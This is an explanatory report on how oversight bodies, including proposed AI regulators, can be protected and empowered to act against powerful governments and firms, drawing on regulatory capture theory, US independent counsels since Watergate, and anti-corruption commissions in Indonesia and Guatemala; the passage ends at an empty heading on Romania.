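# Designing AI Oversight Bodies That Can Act Against Powerful Governments and Firms

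## What lets an oversight body act against the powerful

An oversight body is an institution whose job is to check a government or a company, such as a regulator, prosecutor, inspector or auditor. It matters to its target mainly because it can impose sanctions, which are penalties or orders such as a fine, a prosecution or a halt to a product. Sanctioning a small firm is routine, but a ministry, a president or one of the world's richest companies can often retaliate against the body or the people who run it. Several governments are now building oversight bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). They face the old problem of designing rules that let officials punish someone powerful and still have their jobs, budget and legal powers a year later.

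### Four rules and two powers

Most of the legal protection that lawmakers can give an oversight body comes down to rules on appointment, tenure, removal and funding.

Appointment rules can make it harder for a minister to put a friend in charge of an oversight body, by requiring a parliamentary vote or a choice from a search committee's shortlist. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that the executive branch appointed most of their heads. Parliaments did so in 15% of cases, and only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. Governments can also bypass the normal procedure by installing an acting head, who holds the post temporarily.

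Tenure covers how long an official's term lasts and whether it can be renewed. A term that outlasts the current government makes officials less dependent on the politicians who chose them. Allowing renewal reduces that independence, because an official who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

Under for-cause removal, a government can dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. If removal is at will, it can dismiss them at any time and for any reason, so a long term protects them much less. Many US regulators have been removable at will since a 2026 Supreme Court ruling. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests partly making up for the lost protection with clearer statutes, more transparency, and rules that nobody can change for a fixed period.

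Funding arrangements determine who pays for an oversight body, who decides its budget, and how often that budget is set. The OECD's *Financial resources*, which draws on a 2021 survey of 57 energy, telecoms, transport and water regulators, reports that half are funded entirely by fees, 28% entirely by the national budget and 22% by a mixture. For 90% of them, the budget is set every year, which gives politicians a yearly chance to pressure the regulator. The OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators* reports that for more than a quarter of these regulators, the executive can change an approved budget without legislative oversight.

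The US Federal Reserve combines strong versions of several of these rules. Caputo (2024) writes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, that the president can remove them only for cause, and that the Fed funds itself with interest on government securities instead of money from Congress.

Even with all of this protection, an oversight body can't act against the powerful without the power to investigate (demand documents, question staff, test a product) and the power to enforce (fine, prosecute, stop a product). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes bank supervision as a ladder that runs from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to the loss of the bank's licence. Supervisors use the lower rungs constantly, but these work only because bankers believe supervisors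 would use the higher ones. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening, so the case could show either that it was too reluctant to use the powers it had or that those powers were too weak.

Many AI bodies have little power to order anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 144 institutions with some role in governing general-purpose AI, nine of which are dedicated AI regulators. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body that evaluates models, but none has given that body the duty to watch for breaches of the jurisdiction's prohibitions. The institutes measure and advise, and others decide whether to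 act on their findings.

### Threats from governments and threats from firms

A government that wants to stop an investigation can dismiss the investigator, cut the budget, abolish the body or retaliate against its staff. More than a quarter of the regulators in the OECD survey also need approval to hire, usually from a ministry, so a ministry can quietly leave a regulator short of staff without cutting its budget.

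Firms cannot do any of this directly, so they influence regulators in other ways. The OECD's *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025) describes lobbying, political donations, funding for research and think tanks, and control over data that officials need. It also cites evidence that lobbying intensifies as markets become more concentrated and firms grow larger. Firms can also litigate, and a long case may strain the regulator's budget far more than theirs. They can also offer jobs to officials. The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, brings in expertise that public salaries could not otherwise attract, but it also gives officials who hope for a job in industry a reason to be lenient. Studies of US patent examiners and insurance regulators cited by the OECD suggest that this distorts some decisions. Even so, over half of the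 48 regulators in the OECD's other survey placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff held before or after their service.

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* gives the classic economic account of why firms get their way. It argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry wants things that only a state can provide: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and prices with the force of law. The few firms that stand to gain each have a lot at stake, and they can organise. The cost is spread across so many people that each loses too little to make it worth learning about the matter and fighting it. Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year and which he thought voters would have rejected in any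 direct and informed vote. Politicians need votes and money, so they serve the side that can deliver them. On this view, preaching to regulators is pointless, and reformers would have to change a commission's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry.

Regulatory capture here means a lasting shift of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. Readers have long attached the phrase to Stigler's theory, though he never used it in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Capture certainly happens, and the regulators of Boeing and of US savings banks are often cited as examples. Stigler's claim that it happens "as a rule" is much stronger, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, treats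 it as the article's most notable overstatement. His own evidence was mixed. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s were tighter where trucks competed harder with railroads, as the theory predicts, but a parallel analysis of when states began to license occupations gave results that Stigler admitted were not robust. Capture is also hard to prove in a given case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not by itself establish capture, because the industry may have been right.

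A rule that shields an oversight body from politicians can expose it to firms. For example, an industry levy, a compulsory charge on regulated firms that funds their regulator, takes the regulator out of the annual fight over public money. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index of formal protection that counts funding from sources other than the government towards independence, but the index measures independence from elected politicians, not from firms. A compulsory levy prevents firms from withholding payment when a regulator displeases them, but it still leaves the regulator with a stake in the industry's health. Fee-funded regulators told the OECD that the main threats to their funding were economic, such as weak finances among the firms they oversee. A regulator in that position has some reason to hesitate before issuing an order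 that would shrink its largest payer.

A regulator's independence also depends on who sets the fee that funds it. Of the fee-funded regulators, 43% set the fee themselves, which the OECD thinks they should not do without arm's-length oversight. But if a minister sets it, the minister can use it to put political pressure on the regulator. For AI evaluators, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating laboratories pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory pays its own examiners.

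Tenure involves a similar trade-off. A head who serves a single short term does not have to seek reappointment from the government, but will have to find another job, quite possibly in the industry the body oversees.

Oversight officials can have too much protection. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls the threat from the regulator itself the inverse of capture, and criticizes AI proposals for rarely confronting it. Officials whom nobody can remove, defund or overrule could abuse a power to halt products as easily as use it well. For-cause removal is a compromise because it still lets the government dismiss an official who neglects the job or abuses it.

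### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection that a body's founding law gives it. Actual independence is how far it makes its own decisions in practice, rather than following the wishes of politicians or firms. The two can diverge quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Caputo recounts that within days Altman had returned and the board had been replaced.

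Gilardi and Maggetti compare formal and actual independence across 16 European regulators. They score formal independence from the statutes, using criteria such as length of term, method of appointment, grounds for dismissal and source of the budget. They score actual independence from conduct, such as how often people move between the regulator and politics or industry, how partisan the nominations are, and who really influences the budget. The two scores are only weakly related. One extra point of formal independence goes with 0.37 points more actual independence from politicians, with a standard error of 0.43, and the formal score accounts for about 5% of the variation. Germany's finance regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so.

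With only 16 cases, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the law is irrelevant. It is compatible with formal rules having no effect in practice and with their carrying over one for one. *The formal and actual independence of regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) used data on the appointment of chief executives in Western Europe as a proxy for actual independence, and found that formal independence was an important determinant of it. So were the rule of law and the number of veto players, the people or institutions that must consent to a change of policy. This is roughly what one would expect, because a ban on arbitrary dismissal protects an official only where courts enforce it and politicians obey the courts, and a divided government finds it harder to agree on whom to punish.

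Gilardi and Maggetti also found that older agencies tended to be more independent in practice, and that those most active in European networks of regulators stood up best to firms, perhaps because colleagues abroad gave them information and allies. The regulators they studied were not systematically captured or under political control, which counts against the sweeping version of Stigler's theory. But independence did not guarantee vigorous regulation. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff, important powers, and independence both on paper and in practice, yet critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

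### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how protection and powers work together. Suppose that a firm can gain $50 million by breaking a rule. If it cares only about money, it will weigh that gain against the penalty it can expect on average:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the body dares to act × fine

Suppose an oversight body has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and can fine the firm $100 million, but its officials fear for their jobs and act on only 20% of the violations they detect. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million = $10 million, so a firm that expects to gain more than that has a financial reason to break the rule.

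Suppose lawmakers now protect the officials from removal without cause and secure their budget, raising the chance of action to 0.8. The expected penalty quadruples to $40 million, but the breach is still profitable. Even if the officials acted every time, the expected penalty would reach only $50 million, and the firm would break even. Independence without adequate powers therefore does not deter. Raising the fine to $150 million brings the expected penalty to $60 million, which makes the breach unprofitable. Stronger powers to detect breaches would also deter the firm. If inspectors caught 70% of breaches, the old fine of $100 million would yield an expected penalty of $56 million.

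If the fine is raised but officials are still afraid to act, the expected penalty reaches only $15 million. A larger fine can also affect the chance of action, because it gives the firm more reason to litigate, lobby and complain to ministers. If that pressure lowered the chance of action from 0.8 to 0.6, the $150 million fine would produce an expected penalty of $45 million, and breaking the rule would be profitable again.

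### Why AI is a hard case

Only a handful of firms lead AI development, and they are extremely rich. Laws increasingly use thresholds of computing power or revenue to single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into its campaigns for legislation. The firms' deals are also far larger than ordinary fines. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the computing agreements that one developer, Anthropic, entered over the eleven months to August 2026.

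Expertise is scarce outside AI firms. In the OECD survey, which covered regulators of water and railways as well as telecoms, 51% of regulators had trouble recruiting for specific posts, particularly IT and data specialists. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a US government audit that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, and adds that even good engineers in an agency would not know how a firm tunes and deploys its systems. Officials therefore ask the firms. Dickinson traces the result in California's 2018 privacy law, where industry groups lobbied to shape the bill rather than block it, and large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

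Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the courts and to general law. Dickinson's diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy, since judges have the same trouble understanding AI systems and usually encounter them only after someone has been harmed. Firms also don't dominate every channel through which regulators get information. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information and found that, for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. If firms do steer regulators through information, they probably don't do it through public comments alone.

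Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies that they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A ministry that relies on a company's models has reason to dislike an order that halts them. The company can then ask the government to restrain the regulator, so it does not need to capture the regulator itself.

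## Independent prosecutors in the United States since Watergate

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon tried to stop an investigation by firing the investigator. US lawmakers and officials have since devised several ways to protect prosecutors who investigate their own government.

### From Cox to the 1978 Act

In 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor for Watergate, the scandal over a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's efforts to cover it up. Cox worked within the Justice Department, which answers to the president, but a regulation allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox insisted on getting tapes of President Nixon's conversations, Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox on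 October 20.

A federal judge ruled Cox's dismissal illegal because the regulation had still been in force, but Cox did not seek reinstatement. The public reaction had more effect than the ruling. Members of Congress introduced impeachment resolutions, and within two weeks Bork had appointed a successor, Leon Jaworski, with stronger protection than Cox had, since Nixon could not dismiss him without the agreement of eight congressional leaders. Jaworski took the dispute over the tapes to the Supreme Court, which held in July 1974 that the regulation protecting him bound the executive branch for as long as it remained in force. Nixon handed over the tapes and resigned in August.

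Cox and Jaworski each relied on a Justice Department regulation, which the department could rewrite. Jaworski's regulation gave him stronger protection, but he also benefited from the outcry over Cox's dismissal, because a second dismissal might well have ended Nixon's presidency. Congress put firmer protection into a statute, the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Prosecutors appointed under it were called special prosecutors until 1983 and independent counsels after that. *Independent Counsel Provisions* (Maskell, 1998) explains how the law worked by the 1990s.

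The process began when the attorney general received an allegation that a senior official had broken federal criminal law. The Act covered the president, the vice president, the cabinet and some other senior officials and campaign officers. The attorney general had 30 days to decide whether the allegation was specific and came from a credible source, and then 90 days, extendable by 60, for a preliminary investigation. Congress barred subpoenas, grand juries and plea bargains at this stage so that the attorney general could not quietly settle the case. If there were reasonable grounds to investigate further, or if the time ran out, the attorney general had to apply for an independent counsel. No court could review a refusal to apply.

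A special panel of three federal judges, appointed by the chief justice for two-year terms, then chose the counsel and defined the subject of the investigation. The counsel had all the investigative and prosecutorial powers of the Justice Department. There was no fixed term, and the office closed when the work was done. From 1987, a permanent appropriation with no upper limit funded the investigations, so neither the president nor Congress could restrict one through the annual budget. Only the attorney general could remove a counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. The attorney general had to explain a removal to the judges and to Congress, and the counsel could challenge it in court.

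### Morrison v. Olson

The main constitutional challenge came from Theodore Olson, a former assistant attorney general. A House committee had suggested in a report that he gave misleading testimony in 1983 about documents on the enforcement of toxic-waste law. In 1986 the panel of judges appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate him, after her predecessor resigned. Olson and two former colleagues resisted her subpoenas, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988).

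The majority first had to decide whether Morrison was a "principal" or an "inferior" officer. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm principal officers but lets Congress authorize courts to appoint inferior ones. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, concluded that Morrison was clearly an inferior officer. The attorney general could remove her, her duties were limited to investigating and prosecuting, she could pursue only the matter assigned to her, and her office would end when that matter did.

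He then turned to removal. Earlier cases had distinguished officials with "purely executive" functions, whom the president could dismiss at will, from those whose work resembled that of a legislature or court. Rehnquist accepted that prosecution is an executive function but did not think this settled the case. He asked instead whether the limit on removal would prevent the president from doing his constitutional job, and concluded that it would not. The attorney general could still dismiss a counsel for misconduct, and no counsel could be appointed unless the attorney general asked for one. Congress had also not gained any power to control the counsel.

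Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, argued that prosecution is executive power and that the Constitution gives the president control over all of it. He also made a practical argument that does not depend on this reading. An ordinary prosecutor has many cases and too few staff, so a weak case has to compete with stronger ones, whereas an independent counsel has only one person to investigate. A technical breach can then look like a serious crime, and an inquiry that should have ended can run for another year. Scalia quoted a 1940 speech by Robert Jackson, then attorney general, who thought the greatest danger was a prosecutor who picks a person and then searches the law books for an offence.

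Scalia's other practical concern was that voters can punish a president whose prosecutors act unfairly, but have nobody to punish if judges with life tenure choose a hostile counsel. He praised Morrison's impartiality, but thought a process should be judged by what it permits.

Morrison closed her investigation of Olson in March 1989 without charging him, after spending almost three years and $2.1 million on it. Scalia might have predicted such a long investigation of one man's testimony, but Morrison did not stretch the law to get an indictment.

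### What the investigations achieved

The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* lists 20 investigations, which cost about $228.7 million up to September 2005. Twelve ended without charges against anyone. Counsels charged the principal official in only five, and two of those officials were ultimately convicted. Michael Deaver, a former aide to Ronald Reagan, was convicted of perjury. Henry Cisneros, Bill Clinton's housing secretary, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and later received a pardon.

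The Act required an appointment on fairly thin grounds, and clearing an official is also a result, so a low conviction rate does not show that the counsels did poor work. Two early investigations concerned alleged cocaine use by associates of Jimmy Carter, which the Justice Department would not normally have prosecuted even if the allegations were true. In 1983 Congress let attorneys general take the department's usual policy into account before applying for a counsel. One of the two cocaine investigations cost only $3,300, while four long investigations account for about 77% of the total cost of all 20.

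The Iran-Contra investigation was one of these four. Reagan's officials had sold arms to Iran, and some of the profits had allegedly gone to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Lawrence Walsh investigated from December 1986 to August 1993 and spent $47.9 million. He charged 14 people, 11 of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. But the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide, and John Poindexter, the national security adviser, were overturned because their testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced the trials. A judge dismissed another defendant's case because the CIA refused to release classified information he needed. On Christmas Eve 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, two of whom were still awaiting trial, including the former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger.

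After the appeals and pardons, only five convictions remained, those of a fund-raiser, a businessman, the head of a public relations firm, a retired general and a former CIA agent. The convictions of the senior officials did not last, even though Walsh had kept his job, powers and budget for more than six years.

The Whitewater investigation began with a property deal in Arkansas involving Bill and Hillary Clinton and a failed savings bank. Kenneth Starr took it over in August 1994. In 1996 the judges extended his mandate to dismissals at the White House travel office, the misuse of FBI files, and a White House lawyer's testimony. In January 1998 they extended it again, to possible perjury and obstruction of justice concerning Monica Lewinsky, a former White House aide. That September, Starr sent Congress a report on possible grounds for impeachment. The House impeached Bill Clinton, and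 the Senate acquitted him.

Starr and his two successors spent $73.6 million. Fourteen people pleaded guilty or were convicted, including Jim Guy Tucker, a former governor of Arkansas. In 2000 Starr's successor, Robert Ray, said there was insufficient evidence to prove that either Bill or Hillary Clinton had committed a crime in the original property matter. On Bill Clinton's last full day in office, Ray declined to prosecute him over Lewinsky, and Clinton admitted giving misleading answers in a civil case and accepted a five-year suspension of his law licence.

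Both investigations were long and expensive, but they suggest different problems with the law. Walsh stayed close to the scandal he was appointed to investigate, but other parts of the government undid much of his work. Starr's inquiry expanded into a series of matters that had little to do with the original one, and the last of them led to the president's impeachment.

### Why both parties let the law lapse

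The Act expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress let it lapse in 1992, when Republicans were angry about the Iran-Contra investigation, and revived it in 1994 as Whitewater became a scandal. By 1999 independent counsels had investigated the circles of presidents from both parties, and few people still defended the law. *Independent counsel investigations*, a legal survey from the period, describes the statute as popular with whichever party wanted to retake the White House and unpopular with the people under investigation. The Congressional Research Service (2017) attributes the final lapse to debate over the scope, cost and effect of the investigations. Starr himself and Janet Reno, the attorney general who had requested the extensions of his mandate, both told Congress not to renew the law.

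Scalia had predicted in 1988 that Congress would find the law almost impossible to repeal. He reasoned that a party opposed to the president would have little reason to give it up, and the president's own party would not dare to vote against a law called the Ethics in Government Act. The law lapsed in June 1999, mostly because it had an expiry date and nobody had to vote for repeal. That date also weakened the protection the law gave, since Congress could abolish the system by doing nothing. Counsels already at work when the law lapsed could finish their cases.

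### The special counsel regulations

The Justice Department replaced the statute with regulations that still govern special counsels. The attorney general now chooses the prosecutor, defines the mandate, approves the budget and decides each year whether the investigation should continue. The special counsel comes from outside the government and works without day-to-day supervision. The attorney general can block a step that departs too far from the department's normal practice, but must eventually tell Congress. The special counsel can still be removed only for misconduct, a conflict of interest or some other good cause. The final report goes to the attorney general, who decides what to publish.

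These rules make the attorney general accountable for the prosecutor, as Scalia wanted, but they also return control to an official whom the president can dismiss at will. The attorney general can also rescind the regulations without Congress's approval.

Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election was their first major test. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, appointed him in May 2017 because the attorney general had recused himself. The investigation lasted 22 months, cost about $32 million, and led to charges against 34 people and three companies. Mueller reported that President Donald Trump had told Don McGahn, the White House counsel, to have Mueller removed, and that McGahn had refused. Trump denied this. If Mueller's account is right, he kept his job partly because McGahn would not pass on the president's order, just as Richardson had refused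 to carry out Nixon's.

Mueller did not decide whether Trump had obstructed justice, in part because Justice Department policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president. Attorney General William Barr published his own short account of the findings weeks before he released the report, and Mueller complained that the account had caused public confusion. Trump later pardoned several people Mueller had convicted, including his former campaign chairman, Paul Manafort.

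Jack Smith became special counsel in November 2022, when Trump was out of office and running again. Smith charged him in Florida with keeping classified documents and obstructing their recovery, and in Washington with trying to overturn the 2020 election. In July 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed the Florida case. The Constitution lets department heads appoint inferior officers only where Congress has provided for it "by law", and Cannon found that no statute gave the attorney general power to appoint a special counsel like Smith. She also held that he had no right to draw on the permanent appropriation Congress created for independent counsels in 1987. Other courts, including an appeals court in Mueller's case, had accepted such appointments. The independent counsel statute would have avoided her objection to Smith's appointment, because it expressly provided for the appointment of independent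 counsels.

Smith appealed, but Trump won the November 2024 election before the appeals court ruled. The policy against prosecuting a sitting president now applied, so Smith dropped the charges against him in both cases and resigned in January 2025. Later that month the department dismissed more than a dozen people who had worked for him. It also abandoned the appeal against Trump's two co-defendants, which left Cannon's ruling unreviewed.

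### Where the model stands in 2026

The Justice Department has since begun investigating the people who investigated Trump. In November 2026 it assigned Bill Essayli, the leading federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, to examine the FBI's 2022 search of Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, according to Deese (2026) in *DOJ taps Los Angeles federal prosecutor to investigate Mar-a-Lago raid*. Inquisitr's *Justice Department taps Bill Essayli for Mar-a-Lago inquiry, Politico reports* (2026) adds that he will also investigate Smith's documents inquiry, as part of a wider search for an alleged conspiracy against Trump. A judge has ruled that the administration unlawfully installed Essayli as head of his office, but he still leads it as first assistant. Whatever its merits, the inquiry exposes a gap in every version of the rules described here, because for-cause removal protects a prosecutor from being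 fired but not from being investigated after he leaves the job.

Congress could pass a new independent counsel law, but it is no longer clear that the courts would uphold it. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Morrison*, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) it let the president dismiss the heads of a regulatory commission at will. The majority cited Scalia's lone dissent in *Morrison*. It described *Morrison* as having abandoned the old categories "at least for inferior officers" and said it was not ruling on officials who were not before it. The three dissenting justices cited *Morrison* as good authority for limits on removal.

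The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from dismissal by the president. Another, older problem comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), in which Scalia's opinion for the Court described inferior officers as people whose work a superior directs and supervises. An independent counsel was supposed to work without such supervision, so a new statute would probably have to give the attorney general more control than the 1978 Act did, which would make the counsel less independent.

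### Did independence cause the overreach?

Scalia's objection has some support in the record. The Whitewater investigation spread from one matter to another for years. Donald Smaltz spent $25.2 million investigating gifts to Mike Espy, Clinton's agriculture secretary, and charged him with more than 30 offences, but a jury acquitted him of all of them. Most counsels, however, did not behave as Scalia predicted. Fifteen of the 20 investigations ended without charges against the principal official, which would seldom happen if prosecutors were determined to find some crime by a single target. The investigations could still be a heavy burden on people who were never charged. Overreach looks like a serious risk in a minority of cases, rather than the normal result of protecting a prosecutor.

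Defenders of the model can reply that Congress should have kept the protection and narrowed the mandates and budgets. The judges already could not extend a mandate to a new matter unless the attorney general asked. In 1987, Attorney General Edwin Meese refused to let Morrison investigate Olson's two colleagues as separate targets, and the judges held that they could not overrule him. Reno had the same power to refuse Starr, but she served the president he was investigating, and a refusal would have looked like an attempt to protect the president. A better rule might have sent each unrelated allegation to a new counsel, who would have had less reason to prolong an old investigation. That would probably have kept the investigation of an Arkansas property deal from expanding to Lewinsky, though it could have left Clinton facing several prosecutors at once.

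The case for tighter budgets is weaker. When Congress revived the Act in 1994, it added spending rules, audits and periodic reviews of whether a counsel's work was complete, but the Whitewater and Espy investigations still became expensive. Congress never tried a firm ceiling, which would have forced some investigations to end sooner but would also have rewarded targets for delay. Olson and his colleagues held up Morrison's subpoenas for about a year by challenging the Act, and a target who knew when the money would run out would have had even more reason to litigate. If someone could raise the ceiling in a difficult case, the counsel would depend on that person's goodwill.

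Neither change would have saved Walsh's cases against senior officials. Congress had granted the immunity, the CIA held the secrets and Bush had the power to pardon, so each could undermine the cases without removing Walsh or changing his mandate or budget.

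## Anti-corruption prosecutors in Indonesia, Guatemala and Romania

Anti-corruption bodies in Indonesia, Guatemala and Romania brought cases against top state officials, and politicians then weakened or ended each body's work. Indonesia's parliament rewrote the law that established its commission, Guatemala's president let the UN-backed commission's mandate expire, and Romania's justice minister forced out the chief prosecutor.

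A government that wants to protect a corrupt ally has good reason to put pressure on the prosecutor rather than the judge. Voigt and Wulf argue in *What Makes Prosecutors Independent* that this carries less political risk. If a prosecutor quietly drops a case, most people never learn what the evidence was, whereas a strange acquittal causes an outcry because the public has already seen the evidence in court.

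### Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission

Indonesia's parliament created the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK, its Indonesian initials) in 2002, when few people trusted the police or ordinary prosecutors to pursue corrupt officials. A committee screens candidates, the president sends ten names to parliament, and parliament picks five commissioners for four-year terms, renewable once. The state budget funds the commission. These rules were fairly ordinary, but the KPK had unusual powers. It could both investigate and prosecute, and it could tap telephones without a judge's permission. It could also seize evidence without the court approval that other investigators need, as the legal news service Conventus Law (2019) explains. It could not drop a case after opening a formal investigation, which made it harder for suspects to bribe their way out.

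Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) won nearly every case it took to trial in its first decade. It convicted the father-in-law of a sitting president's son, a chief justice of the Constitutional Court, and in 2018 Setya Novanto, the speaker of parliament, who got 15 years for his part in an electronic identity card fraud. The list of defendants is better evidence that the KPK was willing to prosecute powerful people than its conviction rate is, because it could choose strong cases and tried them in a special anti-corruption court.

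The founding law left the KPK's commissioners vulnerable to the police, because the president had to suspend any commissioner who became a criminal suspect and the police could make anyone a suspect. The police named two commissioners as suspects in 2009, after the KPK had tapped a senior detective's telephone. The Constitutional Court then played recordings in public that suggested a plot to frame them, and both returned to work. In 2015 the KPK named the president's choice for police chief as a suspect. The police responded with cases against the KPK's chairman and one of his deputies, and neither man got his post back before his term ended.

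Parliament went further in September 2019, when it took less than two weeks to pass a bill curbing the KPK. Many of the KPK's investigations in the previous year had implicated legislators, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2020), and parliament had tried to curb the commission before. Legislators had also just chosen a police general, Firli Bahuri, as the next KPK chairman, despite accusations that he had committed "gross ethical violations" (The Jakarta Post, *House declaws KPK dubious process*, 2019). President Joko Widodo did not sign the bill, but it took effect by default after 30 days (The Jakarta Post, *KPK faces uncertain future as new law takes effect*, 2019).

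RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the main changes. The KPK became part of the executive branch and its staff became state employees. It needed written permission for wiretaps, searches and seizures from a five-member supervisory board selected by the president, which had 24 hours to answer each request. The KPK could also end cases it had not completed within two years. Conventus Law points out that the new law still declared the KPK independent and free from any influence.

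Widodo defended parts of the law. According to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, he said that other independent institutions, including the Supreme Court, also employed state personnel, and that the KPK would not have to use its power to drop cases. He had a point about dropping cases, because a suspect whom investigators can neither convict nor clear suffers an injustice. The permission rule is much harder to defend, because it let the president's appointees learn of a wiretap on the president's allies before it began. The rule lasted less than two years before the Constitutional Court of Indonesia ended the board's power to grant permission in May 2021 (*Supervisory Board Cannot Interfere with KPK’s Judicial Authority*, 2021).

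The change in employment status had longer-lasting effects. To become civil servants, KPK staff had to take a test on their civic attitudes, and 75 failed. The KPK dismissed 57 people in September 2021, including Novel Baswedan, a leading investigator who had lost the sight of one eye in an acid attack by police officers. Indonesia's human rights commission found that the test had violated the employees' rights. The commissioners' protection from removal did not extend to the staff who ran the investigations.

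The KPK caught many of its best-known targets in sting operations, arresting officials as they took bribes. It carried out 30 stings in 2018 and 21 in 2019, but only seven in 2020, six in 2021, and no more than ten in any year from 2022 to 2024. The pandemic probably explains part of the early drop, but not why the numbers stayed low. The commission still pursued some powerful people. In late 2020 it arrested two cabinet ministers within two weeks, and courts convicted both.

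Surveys also show a loss of public trust, but they are weaker evidence against the law. *Enhancing the Supervisory Board of the Corruption ...* (2023) links the decline to the supervisory board, but also reports that trust had already fallen from 84.8% to 80.5% by February 2019, months before parliament passed the bill. Firli's leadership may have hurt the KPK as much as the law did. In November 2023 the police named him a suspect for allegedly extorting a minister whom the KPK was investigating. He denied the allegation, and lost his post the next month.

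### Guatemala's UN-backed commission

In 2006 Guatemala and the United Nations agreed to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). Criminal networks had penetrated the police, the prosecution service and the courts, so the founders put the new body largely outside the government's control. The UN secretary-general appointed its head, and all three heads were foreigners. Foreign governments paid for it through voluntary contributions, and its international staff had immunity from prosecution in Guatemala.

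CICIG could investigate alongside Guatemalan prosecutors and join their cases in court, but it relied on them to bring charges. Its mandate also ran for only two years at a time, and each extension needed the government's agreement.

In April 2015 CICIG and the attorney general's office exposed a scheme in which customs officials took bribes to reduce import duties. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to renew the commission's mandate, but a week later, under pressure at home and from the United States, he asked for an extension. His vice president, Roxana Baldetti, resigned in May. Investigators then accused Pérez Molina of leading the scheme. After months of street protests, Congress lifted his immunity on September 1. He resigned, and within two days a judge had sent him to jail. In December 2022 a court sentenced him and Baldetti to 16 years in prison each.

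The next president, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned against corruption and at first supported CICIG. Prosecutors then charged his brother and son with fraud, but a court later acquitted them. In August 2017 CICIG and the attorney general asked for Morales's immunity to be lifted so they could investigate illegal campaign funding. Two days later Morales ordered CICIG's head, the Colombian lawyer Iván Velásquez, to leave the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion, but Congress voted to keep Morales's immunity.

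Morales announced in August 2018 that he would not renew the mandate, and soon barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad. In January 2019 he tried to end the agreement immediately. The Constitutional Court stopped him again, but it could not make him sign an extension, and CICIG closed that September. Like the US independent counsel law, it needed politicians to renew it and ended when they did not.

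Foreign funding had not kept CICIG out of politics either. In 2018 the US senator Marco Rubio held up $6 million for the commission over claims that it had helped Russia persecute a family of exiles, which CICIG denied. Morales's supporters called the commission a violation of national sovereignty, and other critics objected to how long its suspects spent in jail before trial. An elected government should probably be able to end such an arrangement, but the decision should not have fallen to a president whom the commission was investigating. A longer mandate that expired in the middle of a presidential term, or a rule giving the decision to Congress, would have made this conflict of interest less direct, though Congress had its own reasons to dislike CICIG.

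The Guatemalans who had worked with CICIG lacked its protection. In July 2021 Attorney General Consuelo Porras, a Morales appointee, dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the prosecution unit that had been CICIG's main partner. Sandoval fled the country that night, and dozens of other prosecutors and judges later went into exile.

### Romania's anti-corruption directorate

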